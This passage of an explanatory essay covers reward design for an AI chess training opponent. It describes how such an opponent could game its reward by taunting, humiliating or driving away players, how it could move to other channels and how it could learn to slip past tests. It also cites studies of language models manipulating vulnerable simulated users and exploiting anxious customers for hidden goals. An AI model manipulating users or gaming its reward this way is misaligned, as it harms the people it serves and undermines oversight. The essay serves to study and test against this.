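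But the longer the delay, the harder it is to know what caused the player's improvement. She may have read a book on tactics or joined a club. Even within a single conversation in *The Assistance Dilemma*, students whose tutors gave away the answer more than 80% of the time improved about half as much as those with the best tutor, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the students' own attempts. Researchers can subtract the average improvement of similar people who didn't use the opponent, as the control group in *StudentBench* allows. It would be easier to subtract the player's own progress in a skill the opponent doesn't teach, but then the opponent could increase its reward by making her worse at that skill.

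The biggest obstacle is the number of positions the player would have to solve. Each test needs about 180 fork positions for a fall in her error rate from 40% to 30% to be twice its standard error. With a test every month, a player would provide only 12 rewards a year, whereas a count of errors provides feedback on every move. A designer would need many players, or would have to train the opponent with another reward and use learning progress to choose between a few finished versions.

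If the reward is averaged over many players, the opponent can also raise it by driving slow learners away. Suppose half the players would improve by 15 points and half by 5, for an average of 10. If the opponent is so unpleasant that the slower half quit before the second test, the average among those who remain rises to 15. Counting everyone who quits as having made no progress lowers the average to 7.5. The Taipei researchers excluded students who dropped out from their results, but checked that dropout rates didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

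### When being upset helps learning

Some unpleasant feelings are a normal part of learning. KQED's *What Do Emotions Have to Do With Learning* reports that students in experiments by the psychologist Sidney D'Mello said they felt neutral only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time they reported feelings such as surprise, delight, boredom, confusion and frustration.

D'Mello's theory is that contradictions and other surprises confuse learners, and that this helps them if the confusion is of the right kind and they resolve it. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014) tested part of this theory in two experiments, in which people discussed scientific reasoning in three-way conversations. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, adds that learners have to make an effort to resolve their confusion and can't always do so. A chess player who can't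 see why her attack failed may learn a lot from it, but only if she keeps trying to work out why.

Research on productive failure makes a similar case for letting students struggle with a problem before anyone explains the solution. *The Assistance Dilemma*, co-written by Manu Kapur, a leading researcher on the subject, argues that withholding information makes students produce their own solutions and draw on what they already know. But too little help leaves them stuck. In the UK classroom trial, human tutors often had to step in because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had run out of patience.

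This evidence supports giving players difficult positions and delaying explanations. It doesn't show that insults help anyone learn, because the material caused the students' confusion and they had a way to resolve it. A player can resolve her confusion about a fork by studying the board, which wouldn't help with a taunt about her intelligence.

A reward for learning progress doesn't distinguish useful struggle from cruelty unless they affect the player's test results differently. Penalising all frustration could discourage an opponent from setting problems the player needs to struggle with, but rewarding only learning progress also rewards cruelty if it works. Suppose a considerate opponent lowers a player's error rate from 40% to 30%, while one that humiliates her makes her practise obsessively and lowers it to 28%. Even with perfect tests, the considerate opponent earns 10 points and the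 cruel one earns 12.

The designer has to decide whether those 2 points are worth the humiliation, preferably after asking the player. She might accept an hour of frustration over a rook ending but refuse even a mild insult. If so, the designer has to restrict or penalise insults separately, because the test results don't measure how she felt while learning.

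## Limiting what the opponent can say and do

The simplest way to stop an opponent from insulting the player is to give it no way to send messages. This works whatever the reward is, and the designer doesn't have to measure the player's mood. But the opponent can also affect the player through other channels. A chess opponent has at least seven, including chat, and each has some legitimate use.

| Channel | How it can help her learn | How it can upset her |
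|---|---|---|
| Chat | Explains a mistake or encourages her | Taunts, sarcasm, distraction |
| Emotes (small pictures or animations) | Acknowledge a good move | A laughing face after a blunder |
| Thinking time | Gives her practice with a realistic rhythm and clock | Long pauses over obvious moves, or instant replies that make her feel outclassed |
| Draw offers | Make her judge whether a position is level | Repeated offers that interrupt her, or an offer when she is clearly winning |
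| Prolonging a won game | Gives her practice in defending | Makes her sit through a hopeless position |
| Style of play | Decides which positions she has to solve | Slow strangulation, or needlessly humiliating sacrifices |
| Order of easy and hard games | Matches the challenge to her progress | Long losing streaks, or easy wins followed by a crushing defeat |

Chat and emotes are the easiest things to take away from the opponent, since a separate program can explain the player's mistakes after the game. Its style of play is the hardest to restrict, because it has to choose its own moves to look for her weaknesses.

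### Switching off chat in League of Legends

The best-known attempt to restrict chat between opponents involved human players in League of Legends, a team-based video game made by Riot Games. Riot first experimented with turning off chat between opposing teams by default, and years later removed it altogether in some regions.

In the early trial, which Riot had completed by March 2013, chat with the other team was off by default, but players could switch it on. Kotaku reports that players had rated more than 80% of chat between opponents as negative in the week before the change. A week after it, negative chat had fallen by more than 30% and positive chat had risen by nearly 35%.

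Most of the remaining chat was probably still negative. If 80 of every 100 messages were negative and 20 positive, the reported changes would leave about 56 negative and 27 positive messages, so two-thirds would be negative. If the 30% fall refers to the negative share instead, that share would drop from 80% to 56%.

*GDC* (Cummings, 2013), a blog post about a conference talk by Riot's Jeffrey Lin, describes what seems to be the same trial. Offensive language, obscenity and displays of negative attitudes all fell significantly. The share of games without any chat stayed at 46% to 47%, so the improvement didn't come from players chatting in fewer games. Lin concluded that shielding players from abuse stops it from spreading, but the people who bothered to switch the chat on may also have been friendlier. The published accounts compare the weeks before and after the change without mentioning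 a control group, so some of the difference could be due to novelty.

Riot Games later announced, in *Disabling /All Chat* (2021), that it would remove chat between teams from all games in which the software picks the opponents. The company said that negative interactions now outweighed positive ones. It planned to judge the change by reports of verbal abuse, penalty rates, surveys and players' comments.

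Riot then scaled the plan back. Sacco (2021), in *All-chat is being removed from League of Legends to ‘address verbal abuse’*, quotes a revised announcement that limited the removal to a test in a few regions where players had been most receptive to it. According to Number13, a small gaming site, all-chat stayed off in those regions afterwards and stayed on elsewhere. Riot doesn't appear to have published the results, and a comparison between regions would be hard to interpret anyway, because Riot chose places where players already liked the idea.

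It's also unclear what the removal changed for most players. Francis wrote in the trade publication Game Developer that the chat had been off by default for years, but Kotaku reported that it was on by default. If Francis is right, the removal mainly affected players who had chosen to talk to their opponents. Those players may have been friendlier than average or more eager to taunt.

Neither episode shows how many errors taunts cause, because the reported measures cover what people said and not how well they played. The default-off trial is also a poor guide to how a trained opponent would respond. Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* (2016) reports that consistently abusive players produced only about 5% of the abuse in the game. Lin attributed most of the rest to ordinary people having a bad day. Having to switch on the chat may be enough to make an irritated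 person think again, but a program that gets more reward by taunting will learn to switch it on.

Riot also showed players short messages before and during games. One warned that teammates perform worse if someone harasses them after a mistake. When shown in red, this warning reduced offensive language by 11% compared with no message. Players who want their team to win have a reason to heed it, but an opponent rewarded for the player's errors would have a reason to harass the player after a mistake.

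### Other routes for abuse

After Riot Games removed chat between opposing teams during matches in 2021, players could still send emotes to the other team, display their mastery of a character and chat with everyone after the game. Riot also kept chat within teams because teammates need it to coordinate, though it admitted that abuse happened there too.

The company has since restricted some of the remaining channels. Dot Esports reports that a later update hid the post-game chat unless a player opened it. In 2023, Riot also changed pings, which are quick alerts that can show, for instance, how long a defeated teammate will be out of the game. Cabreros (2023), in *Patch 13.19 Notes*, explains that many players were using them to harass teammates. Pings about a teammate's status now appear only to the player who sends them, so she still gets the information but can't use these pings to harass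 anyone.

In a 2026 */dev* post on abusive chat, Riot Games announced bans from playing for severe offences such as threats and hate speech. It also plans to let players report people who "move from in-game chat to DMs" (private messages). These examples show that people can turn even a countdown timer into an insult, and that a company may still be finding such uses years after it restricts chat. They don't prove that closing one channel drove abuse into the others, and pings were a problem between teammates, not opponents.

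The change to pings suggests that a training opponent should still provide information but not control how the player receives it. If the opponent detects that the player missed a fork, it can record the move number, and a separate program can explain the fork after the game in fixed wording.

Giving the opponent a menu of polite phrases would be less safe, because it could still taunt the player by choosing when to use them. "Well played" is friendly after a good move and sarcastic after a blunder. The designer can prevent this by having the software send a greeting at the start of every game and thanks at the end, whatever happens in between.

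### Messages with no bearing on the game

A filter that removes rude messages may also miss influence that doesn't depend on what a message means. In game theory, "cheap talk" refers to messages that don't directly change anyone's payoff. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to send such messages to another program while it was learning a task.

The adversary's messages appeared alongside the learner's normal view of the task. The adversary couldn't change the task or its rewards, hide information, or see what the learner did. It could still make the learner do worse or better, depending on the goal the researchers gave it. It could also use its messages during training to shape how the learner responded to later ones, which let it control the learner's behaviour after training.

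This worked because the learner was a neural network that had to learn which of its inputs mattered, so the adversary could choose messages that interfered with what it was learning from the useful ones. A chess player knows that an emote has nothing to do with the position and can try to ignore it. The adversary also practised on many learners in simulation, which an opponent can't do with people. The experiment therefore doesn't show that harmless-looking emotes would harm a person's chess, but it does show that a message irrelevant to a game can still affect learning the game. That is a reason to remove channels the lesson doesn't need instead of trying to filter them.

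### Mittens

An opponent that can't send messages may still be able to demoralise people through its play. The designers of Mittens, a chess bot with a picture of a big-eyed kitten, had this in mind. According to Chess.com's article *Mittens*, the site released the bot in January 2023 with a listed rating of 1, that of a hopeless beginner, although it was as strong as the chess engine Komodo at full strength. Will Whalen, who had the idea for the bot, said the rating was meant to surprise opponents and give Mittens a psychological advantage. A designer should therefore also treat the opponent's displayed name, picture and rating as channels for demoralising the player.

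The chess bot Mittens taunted people in chat with lines such as "You are not long for this game." KSL's *Chess bot Mittens has the snark and the game to leave you*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Chess.com writer Sean Becker led the team that developed its personality. Becker thought it would be "way more demoralizing and funny" if Mittens wore people down in slow positional battles instead of crushing them outright. Its style was modeled on that of Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion known for restricting opponents until they ran out of good moves.

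Switching off the chat would not have changed Mittens's grinding style. Nobody seems to have measured whether that style caused more errors than a direct attack would have, and an engine that strong would beat almost everyone either way. Many people also enjoyed it. They played Mittens almost 40 million times that month, presumably knowing what to expect after the first few days. But a learner who signs up for help with forks hasn't agreed to the same treatment.

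Mittens's designers chose the style by hand. An opponent rewarded for the player's errors could learn a similar style through trial and error if demoralised players made more mistakes. Like Dezfouli and colleagues' go/no-go adversary, it wouldn't need words. Removing the chat would also make the provocation harder to spot, because a parent or coach can recognise an insult at a glance but might have to study a whole game to see that the opponent was toying with the player.

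### Limits on timing

The designer can make the opponent reply after a fixed time, such as five seconds, so that it can't stall on obvious moves or unsettle the player with instant replies. But the player then learns nothing about how real opponents use their time. When a human opponent thinks for a long time, the position is often difficult, and a player can learn to take this as a cue to look harder. She can also learn to plan while her opponent thinks, which is difficult to do in five seconds.

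Random delays are more natural. A separate program can draw each delay from the times people typically take to move, without looking at the position. The player will sometimes wait 20 seconds for an obvious move, but the opponent can't choose when this happens.

The random delay has to replace the opponent's own timing. Suppose the opponent can choose to reply after 2 seconds or after 30, and the designer adds a random delay of up to 10 seconds. Its quick replies will take 2 to 12 seconds and its slow ones 30 to 40. The player can tell them apart every time, so the opponent can still use slow replies to annoy her.

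Neither rule protects the player's clock. An opponent can keep setting positions that take her a long time to work out, then profit when she has to rush. Some of that is good practice, so the designer can't forbid it outright. Adding a few seconds to her clock after every move limits the time pressure but gives her less practice managing her time.

Draw offers are easier to limit. Allowing the opponent one offer per game, and only when an engine judges the position roughly level, would prevent pestering. But the player would then learn that every offer is fair, which isn't true of offers from human opponents.

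### Limits on losing

A rule that ends decided games is meant to stop the opponent from dragging out a win, but the opponent could avoid triggering it. The designer might end the game when the opponent is ahead by 1,000 centipawns, a 97.5% chance of winning on the Lichess curve. An opponent that gains from the player's misery, or just from the extra errors in a longer game, could then prolong the game by holding its lead at about 900 centipawns, which is still a 96.5% chance of winning.

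The rule also takes away practice in defending bad positions. Making the opponent resign when it is losing takes away practice in finishing games, which many learners don't know how to do even from winning positions. It would be better for the software to ask the player whether she wants to play on once the engine rates the game as decided, with no input from the opponent.

A cap on the margin of defeat would be more damaging. An opponent that may never be more than 500 centipawns ahead would have to give material back after winning her queen. She might be relieved, but she would also learn that losing a queen to a fork doesn't matter much.

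A cap on losing streaks doesn't restrict how the opponent plays within a game. If the opponent has to play an easy game after the player loses three in a row, it can still beat her in three games out of four indefinitely. It could also draw a game it was winning just before the cap applied, which would reset the count and might annoy her more than a loss. The cap would also often apply when nothing was wrong, because a player facing an equal opponent in a game without draws has a one in eight chance of losing any given three games in a row.

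A cap also might not help, because the ordinary losses that Gee and colleagues studied had almost no effect, on average, on the next game.

Limiting the number of hard games would still let the opponent choose their order, and the go/no-go adversary caused extra errors through order alone. A separate program should choose the order, using the player's test results but not the opponent's reward. The opponent then couldn't save a hard game for an evening when the player is tired, but it also couldn't plan a lesson over several games.

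### Keeping games close

The designer could instead make the opponent keep every game close. Minibal (2026) is an algorithm for this, but its developers haven't tested it on human players, so nobody knows whether people who play against it would be less frustrated or learn more.

In the simplest version, the opponent chooses whichever move leaves the engine's evaluation nearest to zero. It plays a weak move after the player blunders and plays well when she does. She gets a contest without being badly beaten, which may keep some people playing who would otherwise give up.

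Requiring the opponent to keep the game close conflicts with the purpose of a training opponent. When a player misses a fork, the opponent should win the knight so that she sees what she missed. An opponent that has to keep the game close would either decline the knight or hand one back soon afterwards, so she would rarely suffer for missing a fork. If she noticed the deliberate mistakes, she might also find them more insulting than losing.

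A rule that keeps the evaluation close doesn't guarantee a pleasant game either. The slow positional battles that Becker wanted for Mittens can stay nearly level for dozens of moves while only one side enjoys them. An opponent could also follow the rule by equalising every time the player got ahead.

A less harmful version adjusts the opponent's overall strength between games and lets it punish errors normally during each game. Individual games may be one-sided, but the player will win a reasonable share of them. The opponent must not be able to influence its own strength setting. Otherwise, it might lose a few games on purpose to get a stronger setting, then crush the player.

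### Moving to the next channel

Closing a channel reduces the reward for provocation only to what the opponent can get through the next-best channel. Suppose the invented player makes 7 more errors a game when she is upset, as she does against opponent C. In the table, the opponent uses whichever available method upsets her most often, and the percentages are invented.

| Channels still open | Best method | Games in which it upsets her | Extra errors per game |
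|---|---|---|---|
| All | Taunts | 60% | 4.2 |
| All except chat and emotes | Slow replies | 30% | 2.1 |
| Moves only | Humiliating style of play | 15% | 1.05 |

The restrictions are worth having because together they remove three-quarters of the extra errors. But a designer who checks the results immediately after switching off the chat could be badly misled. An opponent that has only used taunts will cause no extra errors on the first day. After more training, it may discover slow replies, and extra errors will climb to 2.1 a game.

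Even an opponent that can only make moves can still earn more reward by provoking the player than by teaching her. If it gives her 10 fork positions a game and keeps her calm, she makes 5.5 errors on average. If it adopts a humiliating style that upsets her in 15% of games but leaves room for only 7 fork positions, she averages slightly more than 5.5. An opponent rewarded for her errors would therefore choose the humiliating style, even though it gives up three chances to expose her real weakness.

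The designer could also restrict the moves, for instance by allowing only those that an engine rates within half a pawn of the best. This would rule out pointless sacrifices and other obvious mockery, but also many traps, such as leaving a pawn unprotected to see whether she takes it. Several moves often fall within that limit, so the opponent could still pick the one most likely to upset her. Allowing only one move each turn would prevent the opponent from upsetting her on purpose, but also from steering her towards forks.

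The same move can also expose a skill gap and upset the player. A chess player has to face a fork to learn from it, so no restriction on the opponent can keep the lesson and remove the annoyance of losing a piece.

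## Testing whether a reward still pays for provocation

Any of these rewards and restrictions can fail in ways its designer did not foresee, so the designer has to test how the trained opponent behaves. Nobody appears to have published a test for this problem, so this section proposes a two-stage test built from existing tools. The designer first trains opponents against a simulated player whose mood the software represents as a number, then runs a randomised trial with people.

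### Replaying positions with the mood set to calm

The simulation has four steps.

1. The designer trains one opponent under each reward, all against the same simulated player, whose mood can change during a game.
2. The finished opponents play more games, and the software records each position the player faced and her mood at the time.
3. The software gives the player the same positions again with her mood set to calm.
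4. The designer counts the errors that disappear.

These are the errors the player makes beyond those she makes when calm. She makes 7 a game against opponent C and none against opponent A. The designer can find them without a model of calm play, because the software can reset the simulated player's mood.

Some mood-related errors will occur even if the reward doesn't encourage provocation, because losing a piece to a good move can also upset the player. To allow for this, the designer can train another opponent under the same reward against a copy of the player who always stays calm. That opponent can't have learned to upset anyone for gain. If it causes 1 mood-related error per game against the moody player, and the original opponent, which trained against the moody player, causes 4, the reward has probably taught the original opponent to cause the other 3.

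*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes "unit tests" with a similar design. Each test gives a learning program two ways to improve its performance, only one of which works by changing the data the program later receives, such as the mix of people who use a recommender.

Dziwniel and Lu used the replay step when they took boards that players had faced in time trouble and gave their chess network the timing of an unhurried player instead. They also varied the clock gradually, and the network's blunder rate rose from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left. A designer could vary the mood in the same way to check that the result doesn't depend on one extreme setting. Dziwniel and Lu also swapped timing information between positions at random. Swapping moods between positions would show whether an opponent saves its provocation for when it does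 the most damage.

The simulated players should differ in how easily they are provoked, because an average over all players can hide an opponent that provokes only a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved well with nearly everyone else. If an opponent caused 7 extra errors a game for 2% of players and none for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.14 errors a game. The designer should therefore check the results for each type of player separately.

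### A chess engine with a mood

The simulated player needs a mood that the designer can read and reset. Tarun Kumar S's Otter reacts to recent moves and the clock, but it has no separate setting for mood. The engine in *Ailed* does. Its mood runs from −100 (stressed) to +100 (overconfident) and depends on the board. The engine scores its position by adding up material, king safety, mobility, control of the centre and the number of its pieces under attack. Each pawn's worth of material counts for 10 points, and being in check costs 50. In the middlegame, the mood then changes as follows:

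target mood = 100 × tanh(position score / 50)

new mood = old mood + 0.18 × (target mood − old mood)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If the engine is a knight down in an otherwise level position, its position score is −30 and its target mood is −54. One update moves the mood from 0 to about −10. The mood changes much more slowly in openings and endgames.

The mood affects which move the engine picks. A neural network first gives each legal move a probability. The engine discards very unlikely moves, raises the remaining probabilities to a power, adjusts them by rank, caps the largest and picks a move at random from the result. The power has the largest effect, and is 0.5 at maximum stress, 1 when neutral and 2 at maximum overconfidence. With two moves at 80% and 20%, this step alone raises the less likely move to 33% under maximum stress and lowers it to 6%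 under maximum overconfidence.

The study covers 12,414 games against Maia2-1100, a version of Maia-2 that imitates a player rated 1100 and always chooses its most probable move. In the experiment with the clearest results, the engine also took its initial probabilities from Maia-2 and played 667 games from each starting mood.

| Starting mood | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
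| Overconfident (+80) | 41 | 596 | 30 | 50.8% |
| Neutral (0) | 95 | 402 | 170 | 44.4% |
| Stressed (−80) | 123 | 155 | 389 | 30.1% |

The engine scored 50.8% from the overconfident start and 30.1% from the stressed start. But the drop from the neutral start to the stressed start was only about 14 points, and the engine scored about 37% with the mood system switched off. The neutral setting plays better than the network does on its own, partly because it discards unlikely moves. A designer who used the neutral setting to represent a calm player could therefore overestimate how many errors stress causes, and should first adjust it to match the error rates of real players in calm games.

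The starting mood also doesn't last. Games that began at 0 drifted to about −30, while those that began at −80 settled near −40. The replay therefore has to reset the mood at every position.

Comparing errors at stressed and calm moments would be misleading unless the positions were replayed. *Ailed* applied its mood formula to 7,748 games between people rated around 1100. They lost an average of 96.8 centipawns a move in positions the formula labelled stressed and 54.5 in those it labelled overconfident. The formula had no information about how these people felt, and the positions it labelled stressed were harder.

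*Ailed* includes no validation on people, so nobody knows whether its moods resemble human ones. Its overconfident setting seems an especially doubtful model of a careless player, because it plays safely and draws almost nine games in ten. An opponent training against it would gain nothing by making it overconfident.

The engine also responds only to the board, so it can't test provocation through taunts in chat or long pauses. It can test some provocation through moves, because it loses 50 points for any check, even a harmless one, as many as for losing a rook. If an opponent learned to provoke the simulated player with pointless checks, the replay could detect it, although real players might not mind those checks.

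### Simulating a response to taunts

The designer could add a rule that each taunt lowers the mood by 20 points. This would show whether an opponent learns to taunt under a given reward, but not how much taunts affect people, because the designer made up the 20-point figure.

Another test is whether the opponent aims its taunts at players who are already upset. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave customer service chatbots a hidden goal, such as getting a customer to accept a voucher instead of a refund. Simulated customers sent messages that were identical except that some said they felt too anxious to think straight and others said they felt calm. The researchers also recorded what the chatbots did without the goal. Across nine open-source models, the goal raised the rate at which chatbots used customers' stated feelings to influence them by 6.7 percentage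 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

The same calculation for a training opponent would be:

targeting = (rise in taunts at upset players after training) − (rise in taunts at calm players after training)

Suppose training raises the share of games with a taunt from 5% to 30% for upset players and from 4% to 12% for calm ones. The targeting score is then 25 − 8 = 17 points. The score would be 0 if taunting rose equally for both groups, so the designer also needs the overall rate.

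A language model could stand in for the player being provoked, but it might react too mildly to insults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people who contacted the same customer service program. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed too little frustration. When the program made a mistake, they tended to change their approach without complaining. The best of them scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to people, while groups of real people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. An opponent that doesn't upset a simulated player may therefore still upset real people.

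### A trial with people

The trial would randomly assign adult players to a trained opponent or a neutral comparison opponent. The neutral opponent would send no messages and draw its thinking times from a fixed distribution. It should win about as often as the trained one, so that losing isn't the main difference between the groups. On Lichess, though, ordinary losses had little effect on the next game on average. The trained opponent must stop learning before the trial begins, or it could learn to provoke the participants.

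The main measure is the error rate in routine positions, because a trained opponent is meant to cause more errors in hard ones. The designer should define "routine" before the trial, for instance by the share of legal moves that are blunders, and check that the two groups face positions of similar difficulty.

A day or two later, each player would retry the positions she missed, as a measurement and not as a reward. The designer should compare how many missed positions per game the players now solve, because the percentage solved can hide most of the difference. If the invented player's errors are independent, she will later solve about 3.8 of the 5.5 positions she misses against A (70%) and about 10.1 of the 12.5 she misses against C (81%).

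After each game, both groups would rate how angry, bored, confident and focused they felt. If players make more errors against the trained opponent without feeling worse, the cause may be distraction or harder positions. If they play equally well but feel worse, the opponent has still upset them, which a designer who cares about the players should count as a failure.

Drop-out has to count as an outcome because the players who quit may be the ones the opponent upset most. Suppose four-fifths of the players would err in 6% of routine positions against the trained opponent and the rest in 16%, for an average of 8%. If the second group quits before providing usable data, the measured average will be only 6%. If the comparison group errs in 5% of routine positions, a rise of 3 points will then look like a rise of 1. A difference in drop-out between the trained-opponent and comparison groups might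 be the clearest sign that something is wrong.

### How many games the trial needs

The number of games needed depends on the smallest effect the designer wants to detect. A rise in routine errors from 5% to 8% is a reasonable target. The invented player would show this rise if the opponent upset her in 15% of games and her error rate was 25% in those games and 5% in the rest (0.85 × 5% + 0.15 × 25% = 8%).

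Moves from the same game tend to resemble each other, since a player who is upset on one move is often still upset on the next. Thirty moves from one game therefore provide less information than 30 moves from 30 games. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for trials that assign whole groups of people, such as all the patients at a clinic, to a treatment. Here each game is a group of moves:

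moves per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The error rates are p₁ and p₂, n is the number of routine moves in a game, and ρ is the correlation between moves in the same game. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting the effect if it exists, at 80%.

If the moves were independent, the last bracket would equal 1:

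7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055 moves per group

With 30 routine moves a game and a correlation of 0.05, the last bracket is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. The trial then needs about 2,585 moves, or 87 games, per group. These numbers grow quickly for smaller effects, as the table shows.

| Rise in routine errors | Moves per group if independent | Moves per group with a correlation of 0.05 | Games per group |
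|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 432 | 1,057 | 36 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,055 | 2,585 | 87 |
| 5% to 6% | 8,146 | 19,958 | 666 |

The last row is a rise of a fifth, about the size that the Pepper experiment loosely suggests.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but a plausible one for both groups. If the opponent upsets the invented player in 15% of games and her mood stays the same throughout each game, the correlation is about 0.07 in the provoked group and zero in the other. If the correlation were 0.10, the trial would need 138 games per group. Rutterford and colleagues suggest an internal pilot, which uses early results from the trial to estimate the correlation. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that sample-size formulas need care with small samples or rare outcomes and suggests simulating the trial instead, which the designer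 can do with the existing simulated player.

The calculation assumes that each person plays one game. Games by the same person also resemble each other. If each person played ten games and all 300 of her routine moves were correlated at 0.05, the trial would need 57 people and 570 games per group. Playing one game each requires fewer games, but it would miss provocation that builds up over several games. The designer also has to allow for drop-out. If one in five players quit, 109 must be recruited to get 87 finished games.

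The opponent may still be harmful even if a trial finds no difference between the groups. If both groups erred in 5% of routine positions over 87 games each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. That would rule out a 3-point rise in the error rate but not a 1-point rise.

### Consent and stopping rules

A trial like this may deliberately expose people to an opponent that upsets them. In the United States, some low-risk behavioural research with adults is exempt from full ethics review. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3)* quotes the rule, which lists playing an online game as an example. But the exemption applies only if the researcher has no reason to think that people will find the experience offensive or embarrassing.

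Under advisory guidance published by HHS (2017), the US health department, a study can qualify for the exemption even if it causes boredom, anxiety about performance or the stress of a timed task. A study in which a researcher rejects students on a simulated dating app doesn't qualify, because many would feel ashamed or humiliated even after learning that the rejection was staged. A trial of an opponent that may taunt people is closer to the dating study than to an ordinary online game, so it would probably need review. The exemption also limits the whole intervention to a few hours on one day, which rules out weeks of training games.

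Telling players exactly what to expect could weaken the effect, since a taunt may sting less if the player knows it is part of an experiment. Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* requires researchers who deceive people to show that the alternatives are inadequate, explain the deception afterwards and watch for distress. The trial may not need outright deception. The consent form can leave out who has which opponent but tell everyone that the opponent might be frustrating or rude and that the researchers will explain the details later.

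The designer should set the stopping rules before the first game. A player could leave at any time with full pay, and the software could end the session if she chose the highest rating for anger or distress. Somebody outside the team could stop the whole trial if many more people quit in one group than in another. Paying only for finished games would keep upset players at the board and hide the drop-out that the trial is meant to measure. When a rule ends a session, the designer should keep the game in the data and record the early ending as an outcome.

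Opponents that clearly provoke the simulated player shouldn't reach the trial at all.

### Keeping the test out of the reward

Subtracting the number of errors that disappear in the replay from the opponent's reward would train the opponent to lower that number, either by provoking less or by finding provocations that the simulated player doesn't register. A low number would then no longer be independent evidence that the opponent was safe.

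Williams and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to correct their manipulative models. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Repeated testing can cause a milder version of this problem even if the measure never enters the reward. Suppose a designer keeps changing the reward and running new trials until an opponent passes. If each trial has 80% power to detect a rise in routine errors from 5% to 8%, an opponent that causes that rise has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the designer tries five such opponents, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The designer can use early trials to choose between versions,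 but should then test the chosen one on new players and accept the result.
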